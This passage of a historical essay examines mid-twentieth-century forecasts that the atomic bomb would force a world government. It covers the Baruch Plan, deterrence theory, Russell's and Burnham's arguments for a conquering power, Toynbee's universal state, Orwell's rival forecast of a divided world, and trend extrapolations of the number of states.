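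The American government then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to work out a policy. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the report, completed in March 1946. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because as long as governments ran their own uranium mines and plants, inspectors would have to judge whether each government was secretly working towards a bomb.

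The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's fissionable raw materials and carry out all nuclear work that had a military use. States could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants who wrote the report wrongly believed nobody could turn into bombs. The United States would hand over its own bombs and plants in stages. The Authority would spread its facilities among countries so that, if the system collapsed, no state would be left without any while its rivals had several. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme depended on American and Soviet cooperation rather than immediate punishment for violations.

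Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal, changed it in several ways. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His plan removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and left much of the mining and refining to private companies. It provided for swift punishment of violators, possibly by atomic attack. It would also have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States revealed little in return. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped the process early without losing much.

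Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counterproposal. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

Each side's plan required the other to take the first large risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to show the Americans its uranium and factories while they still had the only bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy those bombs without any reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Russell's objection to unenforceable bans applied to the Soviet plan, and a version of it applied to the American one, since nobody could have forced the United States to complete the later stages.

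By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Soviet diplomats also wanted propaganda, and any information they could get about the American programme. In December ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union both continued their weapons programmes during the talks. The number of atomic and hydrogen bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

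Writers disagree about how serious the offer was. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it an early, serious attempt at international control. Zaidi and Dafoe report that at least one historian thinks Baruch designed it as a propaganda ploy, but they do not doubt the sincerity of those who drafted the earlier report. They find that a proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy if a technology is spectacular enough and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. But they also find that such support can be shallow and, from some people, cynical.

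Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough reasons for it. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two powers' interests conflicted around the world. They also warn that this is a single case, that one large shock might have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The point about a shock is a little at odds with their judgment, because if the failure was overdetermined, it would have taken a very large shock to prevent it.

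The failure of the Baruch Plan is evidence against the forecasts because the plan would have required much less than world government. Member states would have kept their armed forces, and the new authority would have dealt only with atomic energy. Only one country had bombs to give up, and the memory of the war was fresh. If fear could not produce an agreement under those conditions, it was unlikely to produce a government with power over all weapons later, when more countries had more to surrender. Fear did have some effect, since the one government with atomic bombs offered to hand them over to an international body, though on conditions that suited it.

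The negotiations also suggest why premise 5 failed. Einstein thought the Soviet leaders doubted they could preserve their social system, and with it their own power, under a supranational authority. Russell pointed out that they expected the other members of the United Nations to outvote them. On either explanation, Stalin could have understood the bomb perfectly well and still decided that an immediate loss of control was worse than an uncertain future war.

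### Deterrence without agreement

In *The Absolute Weapon*, a book he edited in 1946, the Yale naval historian Bernard Brodie agreed with the advocates of world government that there was no adequate defence against atomic attack and that the American monopoly would end. But he concluded that governments would have a strong reason not to start a war if they expected the victim to strike back. He wrote that the main purpose of the American armed forces had so far been to win wars, but from then on "must be to avert them".

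Retaliation does not have to be certain for this to work. Brodie used no formula, but his reasoning is easy to put into one. Suppose an attacker would gain G if the victim could not retaliate and would lose L if it could, and puts the chance of retaliation at p. The attack pays only if

(1 − p)G > pL,

so the threat deters whenever p is greater than G/(G + L). If the loss would be 99 times as large as the gain, any chance of retaliation above 1% is enough. Brodie also saw that having more bombs than the enemy would stop mattering much. If 2,000 bombs could destroy a country's economy, a rival with 6,000 would have little advantage over a country with 2,000.

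Brodie agreed with Einstein and Russell about how destructive the bomb was, but rejected their claim that only a world government could prevent war. Deterrence is also much easier to set up. A government can build a retaliatory force without other states' consent and without giving up any of its independence, while a world government by agreement needs the consent of every strong state. Einstein had noticed deterrence too, and wanted the United Nations to keep atomic bombs for that purpose alone. But he saw deterrence as a stopgap until a world government existed, and doubted that it could keep the peace for long.

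There was good reason to doubt it, because the calculation assumes that leaders weigh gains and losses, that they know who has attacked them, and that the victim's weapons would survive a first strike. The last assumption was doubtful while both sides relied on bombers at a limited number of airfields. It became more secure around 1960, when the United States began to deploy missiles on submarines that were very hard to find. Russell noticed the submarines in 1961 but saw them mainly as a complication. He had considered abolishing launching sites to reduce the risk of accidental war, and submarines made this less useful.

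No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, though nuclear-armed states have continued to fight. The United States fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam. China and the Soviet Union fought each other on a smaller scale on their border in 1969, as did India and Pakistan in Kashmir in 1999. These conflicts stopped well short of the atomic war that, according to premise 2, must come.

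Nobody can prove that deterrence prevented another world war. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that memories of the Second World War, and general satisfaction with the settlement that followed it, would probably have kept the great powers from another one even without the bomb. If he is right, Brodie deserves less credit, but Russell's forecast was still wrong, because separate governments lasted half a century without the war or the world state that he had said must come.

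### Whether fear can create a community

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr doubted the schemes of the atomic age from the beginning. In *The Atomic Issue* (1945), he pointed out that governments could not keep the secret of the bomb or give it to an international commission, because scientists everywhere had known the principles for decades. This was a problem for Einstein's plan of that autumn, which used the secret as an inducement to the Russians, although Einstein did not expect the secret to last.

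Niebuhr made his main attack on world government in "The Illusion of World Government", a 1949 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that people cannot create a government by decree, although a tyrant can sometimes impose one, and that a government has only limited power to bind a community together. Police can deal with the few who break the law because most people obey it without being forced to. They obey because they already share a language, a history, customs or loyalties. Niebuhr thought that without such ties a world government would have to hold its members together by force, and that no government they set up by agreement would have enough force to do so.

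Federalists often replied with the example of the United States, where thirteen states had agreed on a constitution. Niebuhr answered that those states had already fought a war against a common enemy. The framers wrote of a "more perfect union" because a union already existed. His point also weakens Truman's comparison of nations with Kansas and Colorado. Those two states could take their quarrel to the Supreme Court because they already belonged to one country and their people thought of themselves as Americans.

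He then considered whether fear of destruction could unite peoples who had no shared past. He found no case of peoples forming a community because they feared each other, though many had united out of fear of a common enemy. A world government would have no foreign enemy, and any fear the Americans and the Russians felt in 1949 was of each other.

Russell made much the same point in 1961, writing that people unite most easily when they face a common danger, as unruly children suddenly obey an adult when a thunderstorm or a fierce dog frightens them. He called a world government's lack of an outside enemy a "rather grave psychological obstacle". He proposed that schools teach loyalty to the world government and remind people of poverty, of epidemics and of the war that might follow if the government failed.

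This may explain how a world government could keep its citizens' loyalty, but it doesn't help explain how one could begin. The schools of 1961 belonged to national governments, which had little reason to teach children to transfer their loyalty elsewhere. Niebuhr's argument has exceptions, since governments have sometimes built new communities. During the nineteenth century, France turned millions of peasants who spoke other languages into French citizens, partly through its schools and its army. But the French state already ruled those peasants, whereas Russell needed separate, heavily armed states to agree to unite while they still distrusted one another.

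### Herz on the end of the territorial state

In his 1957 article "Rise and Demise of the Territorial State", the German-born American political scientist John Herz tried to explain the effect of the bomb with a general theory that people accept the authority of whatever unit can protect them. In the Middle Ages this was the castle or the walled town. Gunpowder made the walls useless, and protection passed to larger states, which defended a whole territory with what Herz called a "hard shell" of fortresses and armies at its borders. Bombers had already begun to fly over the shell, and nuclear missiles made it almost worthless. If states could no longer protect anybody, he reasoned, the age of the territorial state was ending.

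Russell also described, in *Has Man a Future?*, how artillery had ended the independence of nobles in their castles. He thought that faster transport and costlier weapons generally favour larger states, and that aircraft, missiles and nuclear weapons had made a world government technically possible for the first time. Herz was more careful. He argued that the territorial state had lost its basis, but did not predict that a world government would replace it.

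In his 1968 article "The Territorial State Revisited", Herz still thought that no state could shield its population from a nuclear attack, but he no longer thought that this would bring the territorial state to an end. Dozens of new states had appeared as the European empires broke up, and their people were strongly attached to them. Nuclear weapons were so destructive that governments hardly dared to use them, so in practice most borders still mattered a good deal. The guerrilla war in Vietnam was also showing how hard it was for even a superpower to control people determined to resist.

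The comparison with castles was misleading because a king with cannon could knock down a castle and then govern the land around it, whereas a government with hydrogen bombs could destroy another country but gain nothing worth governing. If the other country also had bombs, the attacker would probably lose its own cities too. Weapons that are useful for conquest tend to produce larger states, but nuclear weapons are better suited to preventing conquest. Since each side can use them for that, they helped to preserve the states that Herz had expected them to undermine.

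### How much of the peace was luck

Defenders of Russell and Einstein can reply that the world survived through luck. If the chance of nuclear war was substantial in each decade, the two men may have described the danger correctly even though no such war occurred. Russell foresaw one way deterrence could fail when he wrote in 1961 that each side's systems for detecting an attack were fallible, so a government might retaliate for an attack that had not happened.

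Something close to this happened on 26 September 1983. Soon after midnight, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three and a half weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that the Americans would not begin a war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

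Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. Nobody knows how close the world came to war that night. But it is uncomfortable that so much could depend on one officer's judgment, and the incident makes premise 2 look more reasonable than the peaceful outcome alone does.

However, the argument that war was likely and the world was lucky to avoid it can support only Russell's estimate of the danger. It doesn't explain why he left out a fourth outcome, in which separate states remained armed and survived, when in 1950 he could already have read about how that might happen.

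Luck also doesn't explain how people responded to their fear. According to premises 4 and 5, they would respond to the danger by creating a world government. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the leaders of both superpowers as badly as any physicist's warning could have. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but each country kept its own weapons.

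## Unification by one dominant power: Russell, Burnham and Toynbee

Einstein thought that if governments did not agree on a world government, the winner of the final war would impose one. Some of his contemporaries thought conquest the likelier route, because it needs only one government that is willing and able to carry it out. With the atomic bomb in mind, the steps are roughly these:

1. One power acquires a weapon that others can neither resist nor match.
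2. Before its rivals catch up, it tells them to disarm or submit, and it attacks any that refuse.
3. It stops everybody else from making the weapon.
4. Since nobody can challenge it any longer, its control of the weapon grows into lasting control of the world.

Between July 1945 and August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, so the first step seemed to have happened already. The third step distinguishes this mechanism from an ordinary victory. A defeated country's physicists would still know how to build a bomb, so the victor would have to keep inspectors, and soldiers to protect them, in every country that might try.

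### Russell's ultimatum

Bertrand Russell described this possibility within two weeks of Hiroshima. In "The Bomb and Civilization", which the Glasgow weekly *Forward* published on 18 August 1945, he wrote that the United States could use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere except in countries that joined it in a close military alliance. He thought this might require one or two short wars. He considered this course worse than an international authority set up by agreement but better than the end of civilisation, and he expected respect for international justice to keep the United States from taking it. Two weeks later he told a friend, Gamel Brenan, that the world could be saved only if the United States went to war with Russia within two years and used the bomb to found a world empire, but he added that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

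By October Russell was more or less advocating it. In "Humanity's Last Chance", an article in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed that the United States and its allies form a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet government refused after having time to think, he believed that war would be justified and that a pretext would be easy to find.

Russell went on saying similar things for three years. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that an alliance should offer the Soviet Union a choice between membership and war. He was inclined to think the Russians would give way. If they did not, and the ultimatum came soon, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government. In May 1948 he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that he did not expect the Russians to yield without war, and that a Soviet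 occupation of western Europe would do damage that no reconquest could repair. He still thought war would be worth while "even at such a price".

That November, newspapers reported that Russell had urged war on Russia in a talk at Westminster School. He replied in *The Times* that he had not urged immediate war and had said only that the democracies should be ready to use force and make this clear to the Soviet government. In 1953 he said the story that he had supported preventive war was a Communist invention. But when John Freeman of the BBC asked him about the charge in 1959, Russell answered that it was "entirely true".

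Scholars still disagree about what Russell had advocated. In 1975 his biographer Ronald Clark used the private letters to argue that Russell's denials were not credible. The philosopher Ray Perkins replied in the 1990s that Russell had usually proposed a conditional threat, which he hoped would make war unnecessary, rather than an unprovoked attack. Perkins's distinction fits the 1947 speech well but fits the letter to Marseille badly, because in that letter Russell expected the threat to fail and favoured going ahead anyway. The two policies are also hard to separate in practice, since a government that makes such a threat must either carry it out when the other side refuses or admit that it was bluffing.

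None of these statements was a forecast that the United States would conquer the world. In the summer of 1945 Russell said plainly that it would not. He worked out how one power could unify the world, and then tried for a while to persuade governments to threaten to do so.

### Burnham's two candidates for world empire

The American political writer James Burnham did turn the mechanism into a forecast. He had followed Trotsky in the 1930s and taught philosophy at New York University. In *The Struggle for the World*, Burnham (1947) imagined two powers with atomic weapons, A and B, and asked how A's leaders would have to reason. They could not rely on B's goodwill, especially since B knew that A could destroy it too. So A would have to strike first, by surprise, and hope to survive any retaliation. B's leaders would reason the same way. Burnham compared two centres of atomic control to "a grenade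 with the pin already pulled", and concluded that only an absolute monopoly would be safe.

He called it foolish to expect fear of retaliation to prevent a war, because he thought fear was the usual cause of war. But his argument works only if A's leaders think they could survive the retaliation. If they expect to lose most of their own cities, the same fear is a reason to wait, as Brodie had pointed out a year earlier.

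Burnham next asked who could hold the monopoly. He rejected a United Nations commission because it would only be an alliance of sovereign states under another name. He thought a world government founded by consent was the best solution but impossible in the time available. His example was the Greek city-states, which shared a language and a culture but failed to unite, even though every adult Greek could see that they had no chance separately against Macedonia and then Rome. Most countries lacked the uranium, the factories or the population to make atomic weapons and rule with them. Britain could no longer act alone, so only the United States and the Soviet Union were left.

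Burnham used "world empire" to mean a state that dominated the world without necessarily ruling all of it directly, that came into being at least partly through force or threats, and in which one nation held more than an equal share of power. Its only essential task would be to preserve the atomic monopoly. A minimal American empire of this kind would be much like the world federation that other people were campaigning for, except that one member would keep all the atomic bombs. Norman Angell, a British writer and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, explained in The Spectator (1947) that Burnham wanted the United States to begin by offering Britain and the Dominions common citizenship and full political union. This union would resemble the English-speaking federation that Wells had expected in 1901.

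That was Burnham's proposal, and his predictions were darker. He was sure that somebody would attempt a world empire, but he left the outcome open. The Americans might win, the Soviets might win, or the two might ruin each other and leave the West to a conqueror from China, India or the Islamic world. He held that the Third World War had already begun in April 1944, with a Communist-led mutiny in the Greek navy at Alexandria. Full-scale war could break out any day, or it could be four or five years away or, much less probably, ten. He expected American policy to vacillate, in which case he thought the United States would probably lose. His longest estimate ran to 1957, ten years after publication, and neither full-scale war nor a world empire had come by then.

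In the book, Burnham imagines a war in which only the Americans have atomic bombs. Their opening attack is a huge victory, but the Communists abandon their ruined cities and fight on all over the world through guerrillas, strikes, sabotage and propaganda, until the Americans lose heart and are beaten. Burnham meant this as a warning against fighting without a political programme. It also counts against his own claim that whoever controlled the atom would control the world, because the Americans can destroy their enemy's cities and still not govern anybody. He admitted elsewhere in the book that the United States had too few men and too little political experience to rule the world by force, and that its soldiers mostly wanted to go home.

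*The Communist Conspiracy*, a review in Commentary, said that Burnham had a knack for reasoning strictly from nearly correct premises to conclusions that were "largely wrong". His weakest premise here was that two nuclear powers could not coexist for long, and most of the rest of his argument depends on it.

### Toynbee's universal state

Burnham supported his forecast with a theory of history from the British historian Arnold Toynbee. In *A Study of History* (twelve volumes, 1934–1961), Toynbee argued that civilisations pass through similar stages. A civilisation grows while a creative minority keeps finding answers to new problems and the majority follows willingly. When the minority runs out of answers, it starts to rule by force, and the civilisation breaks down. Its states then fight increasingly destructive wars in what Toynbee called a "time of troubles". Finally, one state defeats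 the others and founds a "universal state", a single empire over the whole civilisation. The empire brings peace for some centuries and then falls.

Rome was Toynbee's model. The Greek world's time of troubles began with the Peloponnesian War in 431 BC and ended in 31 BC, when Octavian, the future emperor Augustus, defeated his last rival at Actium.

However, a universal state unites only one civilisation, and several can exist at once, as Rome and Han China did. To get from this pattern to a government of the whole Earth, Burnham had to add the premise that Western civilisation had come to dominate all others. He admitted that the laws of past civilisations were "very doubtfully known" and that Toynbee had never committed himself to the parallel between Rome and the modern West.

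Toynbee came much closer to doing so in November 1952. According to TIME's *Reflections* (1952), he told a philosophical society at Edinburgh University that the whole planet would be under one political control within half a century, through "irresistible military power in some single set of hands". He spoke without a prepared text and no reporters were present, so the magazine presumably got his words secondhand. Toynbee would not say whether unification would take a world war, or which power would achieve it. But he imagined the United States in charge, with the Soviet Union tacitly accepting this because it was afraid to fight.

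Toynbee compared the political map of 2002 to that of AD 102, when three empires covered the lands from Britain to India: the Roman, the Parthian in Iran and Iraq, and a third in India and central Asia. The other two were formally independent of Rome, but he said they acknowledged its supremacy. He predicted that the Americans would likewise leave their allies formally sovereign, a technique they had learned in Latin America. Every country would call itself democratic, but officials would make most decisions, and the state would regulate how many children people had. Deprived of material freedom, people would turn from technology back to religion, perhaps starting in India.

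The Roman example describes less power than the prediction it was supposed to illustrate. Irresistible power in one set of hands would amount to a world government, but a leading state has no jurisdiction over two other empires that merely treat it with respect. Even Rome's supremacy is doubtful. The Parthians destroyed a Roman army at Carrhae in 53 BC. The emperor Trajan invaded Parthia in AD 114 and captured its capital, but his successor Hadrian gave up the conquests in AD 117.

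By 2002 the Soviet Union had dissolved and no other country's armed forces came close to those of the United States. Toynbee deserves some credit, because few people in 1952 would have expected this. But Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads, and even allies could resist American pressure. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory.

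Many historians objected to Toynbee's method. The Dutch historian Pieter Geyl, who debated him on BBC radio in 1948, complained that Toynbee called his work empirical but chose the facts that suited his pattern. For example, the list of universal states that Burnham drew from Toynbee counts the Abbasid caliphate, founded in AD 750, as the resumption of a Persian empire that Alexander had destroyed more than a thousand years earlier. A historian who can join and divide empires this freely can find a universal state for almost any civilisation.

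The dates are just as flexible. Toynbee said the idea of comparing civilisations came to him in 1914, when he was teaching Thucydides and felt that the Greeks of 431 BC had already lived through what Europe was entering. If 1914 corresponds to 431 BC, the West's universal state should arrive around 2314. Burnham thought the West of 1947 had reached the stage of the Punic Wars, which would put the empire one or two centuries away. At Edinburgh, Toynbee matched 2002 with a year when the Roman Empire was already more than a century old. The theory gives no basis for choosing among these three comparisons, so it can't support a forecast of fifty years.

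### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The American nuclear monopoly gave unification by one dominant power its best chance so far. The US government kept the American figures below secret for decades before declassifying them. The Soviet figures are estimates by the nuclear analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
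| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |

When Russell addressed the Royal Empire Society, the United States had just over a dozen atomic bombs and could not have dropped even those quickly. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, in his 1983 article "The Origins of Overkill", found that the Americans stored their bombs in pieces and that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them, all at one base in New Mexico. These planes could not fly from America to Moscow and back, so any attack depended on bases in Britain or elsewhere abroad. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, not one crew finished the mission as planned. Burnham had doubted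 in his book that the means for a mass attack existed in 1946, but he expected that to change soon.

Even a successful attack might not have been enough. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the effects of bombing 70 Soviet cities, as the war plan at the time required. It estimated that if every bomb reached its target, the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not think this would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning western Europe. That judgment is plausible, since the Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war against Germany and still won.

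The Soviet army therefore deterred an American attack before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. An ultimatum of the kind Russell proposed would have put Paris and Brussels at risk along with Moscow, and Russell said roughly this to Walter Marseille.

The other difficulty was time, because the monopoly lasted just over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years, and the Franck Report said much the same. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need 15 or 20 years. Burnham wrote in 1947 that the Soviets would have atomic weapons within five years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953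 as the most probable. It repeated this estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the test, although an American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), written partly for what it might suggest about other transformative technologies such as AI, helps to explain why the American lead was so short. All five major powers in the Second World War tried to develop a bomb. After news of nuclear fission spread in January 1939, three groups or individuals independently saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. The basic idea was therefore never an American secret, and Soviet spies obtained many of the details.

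The Americans and the British tried something like the third step of the mechanism by buying up uranium. By the end of the war, according to Ord, they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. But low-grade ore is too common to control in the long run. The Soviets also found uranium in defeated Germany, and the head of their programme said this let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier.

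Some Americans wanted to enforce the monopoly. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would let no country outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons, and would destroy the plants of any that began to make them. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that such thinking was quite common among officers and officials, particularly after the Soviet test. But it never became policy. Americans had just fought a world war and wanted their army home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later. President Truman told his advisers in 1948 that the bomb killed women and children and was not for military uses. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested that the country might start a war to compel peace. The administration disowned the speech, and soon after, the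 air force suspended a general who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants.

George Orwell had predicted this restraint in his 1947 essay "Toward European Unity". He thought the Americans were unlikely to use their bombs while the Russians had none, because a preventive war was "a crime not easily committed by a country that retains any traces of democracy". He added that such a war would solve nothing, since new empires and rivalries would follow.

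Nobody delivered an ultimatum, so we can't be sure Stalin would have refused one. Japan surrendered within days of the two atomic attacks, then let the Americans occupy it and write its constitution, but it had already lost its navy, its empire was collapsing, and the Soviet Union declared war on it in the same week. Stalin's behaviour during the monopoly suggests he was harder to frighten. In June 1948, when the Americans had about 50 atomic bombs and he had none, he blocked the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until May 1949, and an airlift of food and coal did more to defeat it than the threat of bombing.

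Burnham, and Russell at his most hopeful, treated the American nuclear monopoly as if it were already decisive. To force a surrender, the United States needed to have enough bombs and aircraft while no other country had a bomb, and these two conditions were never met at the same time. By 1952 it had more than 800 weapons, but the Soviet Union had about 50. A government doesn't have irresistible power if it is sure it can destroy its rival but not that it can avoid losing its own cities or its allies.

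### Toynbee's change of mind

By the spring of 1967, Toynbee had given up on conquest as a route to world government. The Soviet Union had by then built thousands of warheads, and missiles that could reach any American city. In *Peace, Empire, and World Government*, Toynbee (1967) wrote that trying to unite the world by force would now be "a symptom of suicidal mania". He thought world government could come only by mutual consent, if at all.

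In 1967 Toynbee told the history of Europe since 1494 as a series of failed bids for domination by the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany. France had stopped the Habsburgs, and coalitions had stopped the others. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in *A Study of History*, where one state eventually defeats the rest. Toynbee now rather regretted the outcome. He thought that Napoleon's defeat had ended the chance of unifying the world before the atomic bomb. If Napoleon had united western and central Europe for good, Toynbee believed, the French would sooner or later have added everybody else. In 1952 he had expected a conqueror to succeed within the next fifty years.

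Toynbee's new route did not require everyone's consent. He estimated that the United States and the Soviet Union still held about 90% of the world's power, though their share was shrinking because other countries were getting the bomb and China was rising. If fear of China brought the two together, he thought, they could govern the world jointly and stop anyone else from fighting an atomic war. He said he would settle for a "Russo-American joint dictatorship" as a start, though he expected the other 123 states to be very hard to reconcile to it.

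Part of this did happen. In July 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which most other countries would agree never to acquire them. The two superpowers shared an interest in limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but this did not lead them to merge their forces or govern anyone together. China, the country that was supposed to unite them, grew closer to the United States after President Nixon's visit in 1972.

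Toynbee also made a different kind of claim in the article. At Edinburgh he said that unification would happen by a certain time. In 1967 he said that world government had become necessary for the survival of the human race and would be very hard to establish. He thought the need was greater than ever, but he no longer gave a date or expressed much confidence that it would be met. Wells, as we saw, also kept his conclusion while changing his account of how the world would reach it. Once the expected route to world government is gone, the need for it gives us no reason to expect it.

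### Orwell's rival forecast

A few writers expected the bomb to keep the world divided. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (*Tribune*, 19 October 1945), Orwell argued that cheap, simple weapons such as the musket gave ordinary people and small nations a chance, while expensive ones such as tanks and battleships favoured strong states. He thought the bomb was so costly that only three or four countries could make it. He therefore expected two or three "monstrous super-states", each with the bomb and each unable to conquer the others. They would probably agree tacitly never to use it on one another and would threaten only those who could not hit back. Large wars would end, but an indefinite "peace that is no peace" would follow. Orwell called the relations between such states a "cold war" before the phrase became common.

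Orwell took the idea of three great states, based on Europe, Asia and America, from Burnham's earlier book, *The Managerial Revolution* (1941). Burnham had thought a single world state would be too hard to conquer and administer, but he changed his mind because of the bomb, and by 1947 he expected one empire. Orwell kept the older forecast because he assumed that the Russians would have the bomb within a few years and that this would make the powers equal. Burnham made a similar assumption about Soviet progress but concluded that somebody would have to strike first.

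Orwell was right on the main point and Burnham was wrong. Two superpowers armed themselves, did not conquer each other, and kept to an unwritten rule against using nuclear weapons. Orwell also expected the third great state to be East Asia led by China, which he described as still only potential.

Orwell thought that the bomb might rob "exploited classes and peoples" of any power to revolt, but dozens of colonies became independent over the next thirty years. Guerrillas later defeated the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, mostly with the rifles and other light weapons that he had called democratic. The three empires never became self-contained either, since trade and travel across most frontiers grew enormously. The bomb also became cheaper. Ord notes that after the war small teams in both countries built working centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times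 as efficiently as the wartime methods. Pakistan, a poor country, later used centrifuges to build its bomb.

In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), Orwell listed Burnham's wartime predictions: Germany would win, it would not attack the Soviet Union until it had beaten Britain, and the Soviet Union would then break apart. Orwell put dates to Burnham's predictions and found that each time he had predicted "a continuation of the thing that is happening". Burnham expected the Soviet Union to lose when the Germans were outside Moscow, but by the winter of 1944–45, when Soviet armies were advancing through eastern Europe, he was predicting that it would dominate all of Eurasia.

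Orwell blamed this on the worship of power, which makes whoever is winning look invincible. He thought it also led people to expect change to come faster and more completely than it does. That second criticism also fits *The Struggle for the World*, which Burnham had not yet published when Orwell wrote. Burnham wrote the book when only America had the bomb and Soviet influence was spreading, and he extrapolated from both to a final contest within about ten years. It is harder to show that he worshipped power, and a forecaster could make the same mistake by giving too much weight to recent news.

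Orwell showed some of the same habit in his own 1945 article. He wrote that the general drift was towards an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity", and could see nothing to upset the balance except slow changes in population. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) faulted him for not considering what would happen if one of the superstates collapsed. That criticism is fair to the 1945 article, but at the end of his essay on Burnham, Orwell wrote that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish, because slavery could no longer support a stable society. He thought that Soviet policies, if they continued, would lead to an atomic war first.

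The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 without a war. Its collapse left the United States without an equal for the first time since 1949, but did not give it the nuclear monopoly that Burnham had thought essential. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia over the next five years, and Russia kept enough warheads to destroy any country that tried to conquer it.

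## Extrapolating the falling number of states

The breakup of the Soviet Union also undermined a statistical forecast of world government. In 1967 the American anthropologist Raoul Naroll studied past empires and put the chance of a world state by 2200 at 50%. One of his starting assumptions, quoted in the political scientist Rein Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), was that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. Naroll saw no reason to expect that country to shrink or break up. It covered about 22.3 million square kilometres, whereas Russia, the largest state since 1991, covers 17.1 million.

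Over thousands of years, independent political units have become fewer and larger. Several other social scientists fit a curve to this trend and extended it to the date when only one unit would be left. Unlike Russell or Burnham, they didn't have to say who would unite the world or why. Their dates are centuries or millennia away, so we can't yet tell whether they are right. But we can check how much the dates depend on the choice of data and curve, and what has happened to the trend since 1945.

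### From half a million villages to 193 states

The American anthropologist Robert Carneiro spent much of his career studying the early part of the trend. In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, he estimated that the number of independent units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. He counted 193 in 2005 and called the trend towards a world state irresistible.

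Carneiro compared two parts of South America to explain how the process began. In the Amazon forest, where he had done fieldwork, a village that lost a war could move away and clear new fields about as good as the old ones. On the coast of Peru, the fertile land lay in short river valleys between desert, mountains and sea. Once a valley was full, villages that lost a war had nowhere to go and had to submit. Victorious villages grew into chiefdoms, and strong chiefdoms conquered weak ones until a single ruler held the whole valley. Carneiro found similar barriers around the early states of Egypt, Mesopotamia and Mexico.

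Today people have even fewer places to escape to, since states claim nearly all the land on Earth. But Carneiro's process works through conquest, and he thought that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. He also wrote that a victorious chief usually left the defeated chiefs in office, and that they broke away when they saw a chance. In the sixteenth century the chief of Coosa, in what is now the US state of Georgia, needed Spanish soldiers to help him punish one such rebel. Carneiro made a similar point about the Iraq War, that invading a country is much easier than pacifying it. So he had good reasons to doubt that conquest could complete the trend, even though he called it irresistible.

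### Fitting a curve to the size of empires

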